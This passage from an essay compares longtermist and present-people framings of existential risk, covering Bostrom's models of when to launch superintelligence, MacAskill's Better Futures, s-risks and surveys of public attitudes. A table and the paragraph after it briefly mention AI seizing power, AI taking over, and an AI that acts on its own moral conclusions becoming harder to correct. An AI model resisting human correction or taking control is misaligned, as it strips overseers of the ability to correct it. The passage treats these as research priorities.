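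A commenter on Lifland's post, who had helped produce cost estimates for resilient food, said that spending on it was more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities only for the first few hundred million dollars. The corresponding figure for AI safety was about $3 billion.

### Institutions that keep risk low

A donor who counts only people alive now wants existential risk to be low for the next few decades, while a longtermist needs it to stay low after that, because the very large values in the longtermist case depend on existential security. One commenter on Alexander's post called this a key, rarely discussed difference, and suggested that longtermists might favour international cooperation or faster technological progress over work on particular dangers.

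Either framing could justify strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Ord recommends raising its budget to $80 million a year, and Shulman and Thornley want its staff to have the power to investigate suspected breaches. Inspectors could start work within a few years and protect people alive today.

Suppose diplomats could get either weak inspections next year or a much stronger treaty that takes effect in 50 years and lasts for centuries. If everyone lives to 70 and ages are spread evenly, only 29% of people alive today would still be alive when the stronger treaty began, and they would all be over 50. Someone who counts only people alive today should take the weak inspections. A longtermist might wait for the stronger treaty if she thought humanity was likely to survive that long. She might also invest money now for a later generation to spend on dangers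 that don't exist yet, which would be of almost no use to anyone alive today.

### Bad values and better futures

The longtermist priorities that have changed most since 2022 concern what kind of future humanity gets if it survives. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two quantities. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future worth roughly nothing. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

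Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and the future would then be 10% as good as it could be, which is close to MacAskill's view. The expected value of the future is 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

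The factor of 36 is sensitive to both guesses. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range from 1.9, if survival is 65% and quality is 50%, to 9,801, if survival is 99% and quality is 1%. Quality is especially hard to estimate because it compares the future with a best case that nobody can describe. MacAskill thinks the world could become wonderful by our standards and still fall far short of that best case. People alive now would presumably be delighted with such a world, so a donor who counts only them has no reason to pay for improvements beyond it.

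Forethought also argues that preventing a catastrophe may protect a worse future than one would expect. In one example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the maximum, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she lives in the badly run world. The future she has saved is then worth 1.9% of the maximum on average, rather than the 10% average across the two worlds. The example assumes a strong link between risk and bad government, which Forethought accepts is debatable. The argument is irrelevant to a donor who counts present lives, because the people she saves are worth saving in either world.

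What could anyone do about flourishing today? Forethought offers a list of projects, with the warning that many may prove misguided or even harmful. Some of them would also benefit people alive now:

| Project | Benefit to people alive now | Benefit to later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a small group from using AI to seize power | Citizens keep their rights | No regime that AI keeps in power indefinitely |
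| Give AI good values, besides keeping it under control | Leaders get better advice | If AI takes over anyway, it may still build something good |
| Limit claims to resources in space | No country can use them to outgrow all the others | A fairer division of nearly everything humanity will ever use |
| Make new global institutions expire unless renewed | Countries are readier to join | Fewer permanent mistakes |
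| Decide what rights AI systems should have | AI may have less reason to take over | Most future beings may be digital |

The project on AI values shows how the two framings can rank work differently even within AI safety. Research on control tries to ensure that an AI can't do harm even if its goals are harmful. Someone who counts only present people should care most about this research and about making AI accept human correction. If an AI killed everyone, it wouldn't matter to her whether it then filled the galaxy with paperclips or with a thriving civilization of its own, but it would matter enormously to many longtermists. Forethought admits that improving an AI's values can conflict with keeping it under control, since an AI that reflects on morality and acts on its conclusions may be harder to correct.

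Very few people work on these projects, and Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. Most people don't want to die, so they will probably pay more to reduce existential risk as they come to believe in it, but hardly anyone wants distant star systems put to good use. This lack of interest also makes progress harder, because advocates have to persuade people to care about something new. Some may also object, such as companies that profit from owning AI systems and may not want those systems to have rights. A laboratory can fund safety research by itself, while rules about space need governments to agree. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that flourishing is in the same range of priority as survival.

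Nanda doubted in a 2022 reply to MacAskill that slow efforts to change society's values would matter if transformative AI was less than 20 years away. The newer list partly addresses this concern, since most of it involves decisions people will make while developing advanced AI. The list also makes longtermism look more conventional. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* noticed that it leads back to peace, democracy and good governance, which many people already support for ordinary reasons.

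### Risks of vast future suffering

Some longtermists worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Commenters on Alexander's post mentioned a totalitarian regime that becomes stable more than a century from now, computer simulations whose inhabitants suffer, and settlers who spread wild animals to other planets. Nearly all the victims would be beings who don't exist yet, so a donor who counts only people alive now has little reason to fund work to prevent these risks unless the disaster could begin in her lifetime.

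Longtermists disagree about how much s-risks matter. Those who think happy lives can make up for miserable ones may treat s-risks as one danger among several, while those who give priority to preventing suffering may put them first. The second group may also have doubts about refuges, because rebuilding civilization makes future suffering possible again. They could disagree with MacAskill about refuges more than a donor who has never thought about future generations would.

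Organized work on s-risks is small and has recently lost some of its leaders. The Center on Long-Term Risk researches how to reduce these risks. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, its departing executive director, Jesse Clifton, wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether such projects reduce suffering or increase it. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she was leaving for Forethought after six months as interim research director because she expected to do more good working on other longtermist priorities.

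According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, many promising technical projects depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. The organization planned to spend the year building expertise and working relationships with these groups, and studying when an intervention can be trusted to reduce s-risks. Its day-to-day work may therefore resemble ordinary AI safety research, though its reasons for doing that work are about as far from the near-term framing as any in this debate.

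### Is the agreement suspicious?

Lewis, Lifland and a commenter on Alexander's post were all suspicious of the idea that the same causes should come first whether or not people count future generations. Counting future generations adds an enormous number of people to consider, so it would be surprising if priorities stayed the same. The commenter allowed for some overlap, since much of what makes life good today should also make it good later.

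The agreement may also reflect motivated reasoning. A longtermist who has already chosen to work on AI would like to find that everyone else has reason to support her, so she may not look very hard for mistakes in an argument for that conclusion.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the two framings may still agree, because the disasters most likely to end humanity would also kill billions of people, and governments have done so little about them that good projects are still cheap. In 2019 the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity, much of it on measures ill-suited to the worst threats. Shulman and Thornley put yearly spending on AI risk at under $100 million, though their estimate relies on a 2020 figure and investment has grown since. They also think international cooperation would bring the framings closer. For example, replacing fossil fuels may cost one country more than it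 gains but be worthwhile for a group of countries, and slowing climate change would make humanity less vulnerable to other disasters.

This explains well why both framings favour preventing pandemics and AI disasters, but it doesn't extend to refuges, s-risks or the use of distant galaxies, where people alive now would gain little or nothing. It also suits a government better than a donor, because a government can fund every project that passes its test and so may not need to know which is best. A donor with $10 million has to choose, and if the risks of nuclear war and engineered disease cost the same to reduce, her choice could depend on whether she counts present lives or existential risk.

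## When to accept a dangerous technology that could also extend lives

Most of the projects compared so far cost only money. Delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could also lead to deaths, because the technology that might kill everyone might also cure ageing. A delay gives researchers time to make it safer, but many people alive today would die of old age in the meantime, while later generations would lose almost nothing. Someone who counts only present people may therefore accept a much higher risk of extinction than a longtermist would. MacAskill foresaw this split in his 2022 reply to Alexander.

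### The surgery comparison

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist. His working paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could develop cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

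Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation could kill her at once, but without it she will probably die fairly soon, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She might do well to wait for a better surgeon, if she can survive the wait. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used. A person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but refusing to build superintelligence would not protect anyone from ageing.

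He takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of existing people. He also leaves out considerations that most educated people would find outlandish, such as digital minds or the idea that we live in a simulation. His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. This is world life expectancy, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded.
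2. With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately.
4. Launching raises life expectancy if **(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

At a risk of 97%, the 3% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have without the launch. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 98.6%.

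The acceptable risk falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. Doubt about whether a cure will come has less effect, since a 10% chance of a cure for everyone, with no gain otherwise, would still put the acceptable risk at 77%. Unequal access could matter much more. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000.

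### How long to wait

Bostrom next adds the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 18%, which raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But the model assumes people have 40 years left on average, so 2.5% of those alive today die during that year. The gain and the loss are about equal, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting raises the chance of survival by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

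Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. Fast research soon makes the risk low enough, while very slow research barely reduces it as people die waiting. The longest waits occur when the risk is very high and research makes slow but steady progress.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, and most people's deaths are decades away. If the death rate stayed at its current level, the best wait when the risk starts at 20% would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure is somewhat lower, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait is still years long.

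Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another:

| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
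| Each extra year of life adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting future years of life makes the largest difference to the headline result. At 3% a year, 40 years of life count as about 18, and 1,400 years count as about 33. If the choice is between accepting the technology now and never accepting it, the acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

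The last refinement accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though they would lose nothing on average. This refinement lengthens the waits a little, but the risk at launch is still high, at 18%, 21% and 58% in the three cases.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch. He also considers an opposing view, that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more, which implies that the young have the most at stake and should want a longer delay. Bostrom thinks people find this view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital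 patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should quickly reach the point where they could launch superintelligence, then pause before putting it to full use. He recommends pausing then because he expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers can study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, followed by diminishing returns.

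In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and ordinary research lowers the risk by 5% of its current level each year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% again. If the risk starts at 20%, five years of ordinary research would lower it to about 15.5%, while a 1.3-year pause with the finished system would lower it to about 10.5%. If the developers could choose, they would do best for people alive today by skipping the five years and then taking the pause.

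These rates are assumptions, and the advice to pause is harder to follow than the advice to hurry. A company can hurry by itself, but it can pause only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months. A developer who hurried and then couldn't pause would launch at the full 20% risk, which is higher than if nobody had hurried.

Governments could enforce a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, move the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress might be explosive when it ended. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

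He also allows for safety tests during the pause. The decision-maker then launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

Better medicine could arrive without superintelligence and reduce the number of people who die during a pause. If the yearly risk of death fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system existed, a system with a 50% risk would justify a pause of 6.3 years instead of 1.3. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety research in detail. Bostrom replied that AI short of superintelligence might speed up work on ageing, but that progress so far has been slow. The near-term case for hurrying is much weaker for anyone who expects effective treatments within a couple of decades anyway.

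### The same numbers with the long future counted

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should always choose safety over speed. Counting those lives seems to strengthen the case for speed, because if humanity will one day fill the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, every second of delay loses room for at least 10 trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody alive can change the date of settlement by more than years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. If that future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, about as much as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

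If the 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points, which would justify a delay of 20 million years under the 2003 rule. A total utilitarian should keep waiting until another year of research adds less than a billionth to the future's expected value. That takes about 160 years, by which time the risk is about 1 in 100 million.

This assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the wait. Ord's estimates put existential risk from sources other than AI at roughly 0.08% a year. If a successful superintelligence would end those risks, delay has a downside even for a longtermist, and the best wait falls to about 31 years. The table compares these dates, using Bostrom's 2026 figures for present people's life expectancy.

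| Launch date | Who should prefer it | Risk at launch | Today's people who die first | Life expectancy of people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Nobody, by a small margin | 20% | None | 1,120 years |
| After 8 months | Someone who counts only present people | 18.6% | 2% | 1,121 years |
| After 31 years | A longtermist who expects other dangers | 0.8% | 54% | 660 years |
| After 160 years | A longtermist who expects no other dangers | 1 in 100 million | 98% | 65 years |

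People who care about both present and future lives can choose a launch date in between without giving up much. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% case, they would wait 11 years and could still expect to live 1,008 years. Across the combinations of risk and research speed in Bostrom's basic table, every launch was delayed by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. So the advice to launch almost immediately requires giving future generations practically no weight.

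The two framings disagree about delay, but not about safety research that slows nothing down. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average life expectancy of people alive now if survivors will live 1,400 years, but less than five months if they will live only 40. The prospect of longer lives therefore makes the near-term case for funding safety research 35 times stronger. A pause lasting decades is much harder to justify to people who consider only their own interests.

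Bostrom also considered present people in his 2003 paper. He argued that a utilitarian who gives priority to people who exist or will exist must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age before they can enjoy an advanced civilization. If she sees even a 1% chance that they will live long enough to enjoy it, he thought, she might have reason to favour faster technological development.

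### When the benefit is wealth

Advanced AI might raise incomes as well as extend lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth. In his simple model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of ending humanity. A year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times her annual consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%.

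The first year is worth the risk, but, as in Aschenbrenner's model, people care more about staying alive as they get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
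|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss is already equivalent to 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain, so society should not use the AI at all.

With risk aversion of 2 or more, consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit. On Jones's figures for risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would make an average American's year only a sixth better, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. He finds that longer lives are the main benefit that could justify a larger risk, because extra years are the same kind of good that extinction takes away, and people don't tire of them as they do of consumption. This supports Bostrom's focus on ageing. Someone who expects AI to bring riches but no great advance in medicine has little reason to accept a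 large risk.

Jones's simple model also shows why the two framings diverge over timing. The size of future generations makes no difference to the decision in this model. If there are more future people, more lives are lost if humanity ends, but more people also enjoy the growth if it survives, and the two effects cancel. A society that switches off the AI gives up the growth for good, whereas in Bostrom's 2003 calculation a society that waits can have the benefits later. Counting future generations favours caution only when the benefits will still be available after the wait. If refusing a dangerous technology meant permanent poverty, longtermists might have to accept the risk too.

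Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause and growth without AI. An August 2025 correction showed that in some cases a pause is the best choice.

### Consent and what living people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that most people's preferences differ greatly from the ones in Bostrom's model. He thinks that someone offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for a risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would refuse if the risk were 95%, 20% or probably even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. A company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everybody, whereas a patient chooses her own operation. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

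The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient's children survive her if the operation fails, whereas a failed launch could kill everyone's children too. Bostrom answered a related complaint by saying that a patient may want someone to set out the risks even though the decision is hers, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But if most people would refuse the gamble, a higher average life expectancy is a poor reason to impose it on them.

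Jan Kulveit, another critic, pointed out that living people want more than healthy years for themselves. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom had discussed care for relatives in the paper. He thinks its effects roughly cancel, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He conceded that people also want the world to continue, but said this belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

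The cancellation seems right for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't apply to the wish that humanity should continue, since hardly anyone wishes the opposite. Present people have this wish, so even someone who counts only present people could include it. If humanity went extinct, a couple hoping for grandchildren would lose more than their own remaining years. Scheffler's argument that our present projects depend on later generations also supports counting this wish. The near-term framing therefore doesn't commit anyone to Bostrom's launch dates unless they also think that people care only about the length and quality of their own lives.

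Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second plan monstrous, but the commenter who raised this objection thought the first was even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the second leaves survivors who could rebuild.

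Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable", although his table is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that selecting people and killing them may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Those differences could explain why the second plan seems so much more repugnant. But for people who want humanity to survive, they aren't an answer to the commenter's comparison, which also applies to the later models, in which launching with a risk of around 20% is often optimal.

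Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had followed the same rule. They too were all going to die, and could have gambled everyone's survival on a slim chance of immortality. If one of those generations had been offered a 10% chance of living 1,400 years and a 90% chance of extinction, the simple model would have favoured accepting, and probably nobody alive now would have been born.

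Bostrom said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct by itself. He called it a possible component of a more complex view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories each have some influence. He thought it worth working out what each component implies before combining them, and noted that his earlier papers had done the same for the view that counts all future people. Häggström had expected a defence of this kind and didn't accept it. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, at a time when AI companies might use it to justify going faster.

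Some readers defended giving priority to the living. One shared Hupfer's worry that future people would always outweigh the living, and said he would reject any moral theory with that result even if the risks from AI were higher than he believes. He also thought that a government that blocked a cure by pausing AI would harm the patients who died waiting. An opponent replied that the patients would miss a benefit rather than suffer a harm, because the disease would have killed them.

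But the defender admitted that his case for faster development depends largely on the risk being low. Someone who also puts living people first can still reject faster development if she thinks the risk is high. She might distrust a calculation that relies on a cure nobody has developed, or not want to risk the life she has.

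## How audiences respond to each framing

Häggström's claim that most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble is a guess about public opinion, and much of the 2022 dispute over the longtermist label was guesswork too. Researchers have tested a few such guesses by asking people how bad extinction would be, which issues should come first, or which phrases they like. A framing can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

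### How bad people think extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people would not share his view of extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The study used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. The table gives the share who chose the difference between 80% and 100%, and so judged extinction "uniquely bad".

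| What participants read | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The same, but the victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| The same, but people become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| The three outcomes and a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
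| Survivors go on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855, each split among the five versions. The zebra and sterilization versions help explain the low figures in the first row. When people have fewer human deaths to think about, more of them notice that a species is ending, although the effect of sterilization in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

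Reminding participants that humanity could go on to a long future if it avoided extinction, even after a catastrophe that killed many people, doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. That result excludes participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, but including them makes little difference. Among all British participants, the share was 19% without the reminder and 39% with it.

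The version with the largest effect described a future without war, crime or depression. No honest advocate can promise that, so the 50% is a better guide than the 77% to what a longtermist appeal might achieve. Even 50% may be too high, because participants answered just after reading a reminder of the one consideration that favours calling extinction uniquely bad, whereas an advocate has to compete with everything else on a listener's mind.

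Schubert and colleagues measured whether people judge human extinction to be uniquely bad, and someone can hold that view without giving money or changing careers. They found that 86% of people who put existential risk first held the view, and took this as a sign that it motivates action. But they recruited this group of 71 through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, so some members may have learned the view after joining the effective altruism community.

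In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Respondents averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Many people evidently want humanity to survive even though they aren't convinced that extra happy lives are good. An advocate can therefore appeal to the future without first persuading people of the total view.

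### Concern and priorities

It is also easier to agree that extinction would be terrible than to put preventing it ahead of something else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys and experiments from 2022 to 2024. In the first survey, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. The median respondent wanted to spend 11% of global income on it, compared with the 1% that Ord suggested as a long-term target.

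Another 251 Americans had to rank eight issues against one another. Extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Rankings varied more for extinction risk than for any other issue, so some people probably put it near the top. But the contrast with the 63% is a reason to distrust any survey in which people respond to a message without having to choose between priorities.

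Respondents ranked extinction low even though most didn't think it was nearly impossible. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction within a century, and the median among 143 Chinese respondents was 15%. About three-quarters of each sample said 1% or more, which meets Nanda's threshold, though their estimates covered extinction from all causes and not from AI alone. Yet the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% for extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%. Persuading an audience that the danger is real may therefore not be enough to make it their top priority.

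Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities, one of which was to make the scale of extinction more obvious. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This group would make extinction the top priority at a median probability of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But when they divided limited resources between extinction and five ordinary issues, the two groups gave almost the same answers, averaging 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

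In the other experiment, about half of 568 Americans took 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. Most passed the practice questions. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, from 12% in the untrained group, but changed neither their priorities nor the probability they required. This supports Alexander's view that ordinary people don't choose causes by calculating expected lives saved, and it counts against appeals that multiply a small probability by 8 billion people or by 10<sup>16</sup>.

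Small details of a survey may affect responses more than either lesson did. The untrained group in the second experiment leaned towards the ordinary issues, at −0.68, while the comparison group in the first leaned the other way. The two groups were made up of different people and had answered slightly different questions beforehand, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the gap.

The surveys also asked why extinction would be bad. People endorsed several reasons most strongly, among them the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two are closer to the longtermist framing than to a warning about your own death. But people chose these reasons from a prepared list, and Schubert's results suggest that many wouldn't have thought of the future unprompted.

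### Which messages and labels people like

MacAskill's evidence in 2022 came from private tests by Rethink Priorities on what he called the educated general public. In his comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he listed the three messages that did best:

- The pandemic showed how devastating unforeseen events can be, so we must prepare for pandemics and for other threats to humanity's long-term future.
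- The risk from any one threat may be small in a given year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren will face one are "uncomfortably high".
- We should ensure a good future for our children's children and for "the children of their children".

He concluded that longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions. A critic replied that the results showed risk messages worked better. The critic argued that the first two messages are mostly about risk, and that even the third may have done well because its reference to ensuring a good future also suggests avoiding danger.

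Both readings go beyond the evidence. None of the three messages includes a warning that listeners themselves may die soon, as Alexander's did, or an appeal to care about people thousands of years away. The most distant people mentioned are great-great-grandchildren, who might be alive a century or so from now. The tests are therefore better evidence for appealing to families than for either framing at issue in 2022.

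MacAskill gave no scores or sample sizes, so a reader can't tell how far ahead the winners were. Rethink Priorities lists these tests among its past work in *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, a funding request on Manifund. It says over 80% of its projects were private commissions, many of which it couldn't share. It sought money for public studies because no single organization had enough reason to pay for them.

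Rethink Priorities published the first results in November 2024, in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated several ideas from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third saw only the names, a third saw only descriptions, and the rest saw both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. People also picked it most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular in all three groups.

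Another study gave about 1,200 British adults both names and descriptions. The average scores, out of 7, included:

| Item | Average liking |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, whereas AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were nearly tied. Respondents wanted to learn more about those two than about anything else, and were least interested in longtermism. Pandemic preparedness was well liked, but few people wanted to know more about it, perhaps because they had already learned enough during COVID-19.

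This is the strongest evidence so far against using "longtermism" as a public label, but it is weaker evidence against the idea itself. The American study described longtermism as a view about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and described global catastrophic risk reduction by naming pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. People may have preferred concrete dangers to an abstract moral view. Rethink Priorities warned that a longtermist argument could still do better than an argument about catastrophes, since the studies tested only names and short descriptions. The British participants also saw the items side by side, which encourages comparisons that someone reading a single leaflet couldn't make.

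A third study tested more and less provocative descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 American adults. The provocative ones were generally less popular, but pandemic work scored about the same whether its description mentioned strengthening health systems or man-made diseases that could destroy humanity. So mentioning human extinction doesn't always make a cause less popular.

AI's high score contrasts with the earlier tests, in which it came last among about ten dangers that a government might prepare for. The results may differ because liking "AI safety" is not the same as wanting the government to prepare for AI, and because people had heard much more about AI by 2024. None of these studies compared equally detailed appeals on behalf of people alive now, their grandchildren and distant generations, which would most help an advocate choose between the framings.

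Intuition is an unreliable guide to which framing people will prefer. Before the 2024 results came out, forecasters on the prediction site Manifold bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong. They correctly expected Americans to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", but wrongly expected the British to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction. In later tests, which Manifund also reports, messages containing the effective altruist slogan "doing good better" consistently did worse than those without it.

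### Alarm and hope

Much of what people believe about the two framings still comes from personal experience. A psychology professor who commented on Alexander's post in 2022 agreed that existential risk grabs attention better. People respond strongly to bad news, and films have already made these disasters familiar. But he worried that once people are persuaded, constant talk of catastrophe can lead to burnout and fatalism. He thought positive visions of the future could keep them motivated, and had a hunch that many members of the public would also respond better to hope than to alarm.

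He added that the future has to sound familiar. A civilization of self-replicating machines may excite readers of science fiction, but a religious or conservative audience may see nothing in it worth saving. The most effective version in Schubert's experiment fits this advice, since it described humans living without war, crime or sadness and didn't mention digital minds or distant galaxies. But Schubert and colleagues didn't test a stranger future, so the advice is plausible but unproven.

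A message tailored to an audience can easily fail to appeal to it. The professor thought Christians might care about how many more souls a long future could contain, but several people who knew churches from the inside doubted it. One remembered learning that other people's fates were between them and God, and another thought most Christians would respond better to the idea of stewardship, or using wisely what God has given them.

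MacAskill said that many people on Twitter were hostile to the near-term warning as well, dismissing the danger from AI as a concern of technology enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. The press had mostly been kind to *What We Owe the Future*, and critics objected more to Elon Musk's endorsement and the movement's ties to billionaires than to longtermism. But reviewers and Twitter users are unusual audiences, and the 2024 surveys suggest that the wider public likes AI safety much more than longtermism.

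In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, Seth Herd (2024) takes the case for near-term appeals further, arguing that people usually barely care about what may happen even 20 years from now. He thinks this is obvious from politics and economic life. Surveys in which respondents endorse a duty to protect future generations don't necessarily contradict him, because they record what people say and he is describing what people do. If he is right, a warning about AI in 2050 may also be too remote, even for listeners who expect to be alive then.

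### What organizations did with the word

Several organizations dropped the longtermist label before the 2024 studies appeared. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". It says it often asks how much a grant in this area would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. Someone who cares only about the present generation could ask the same question.

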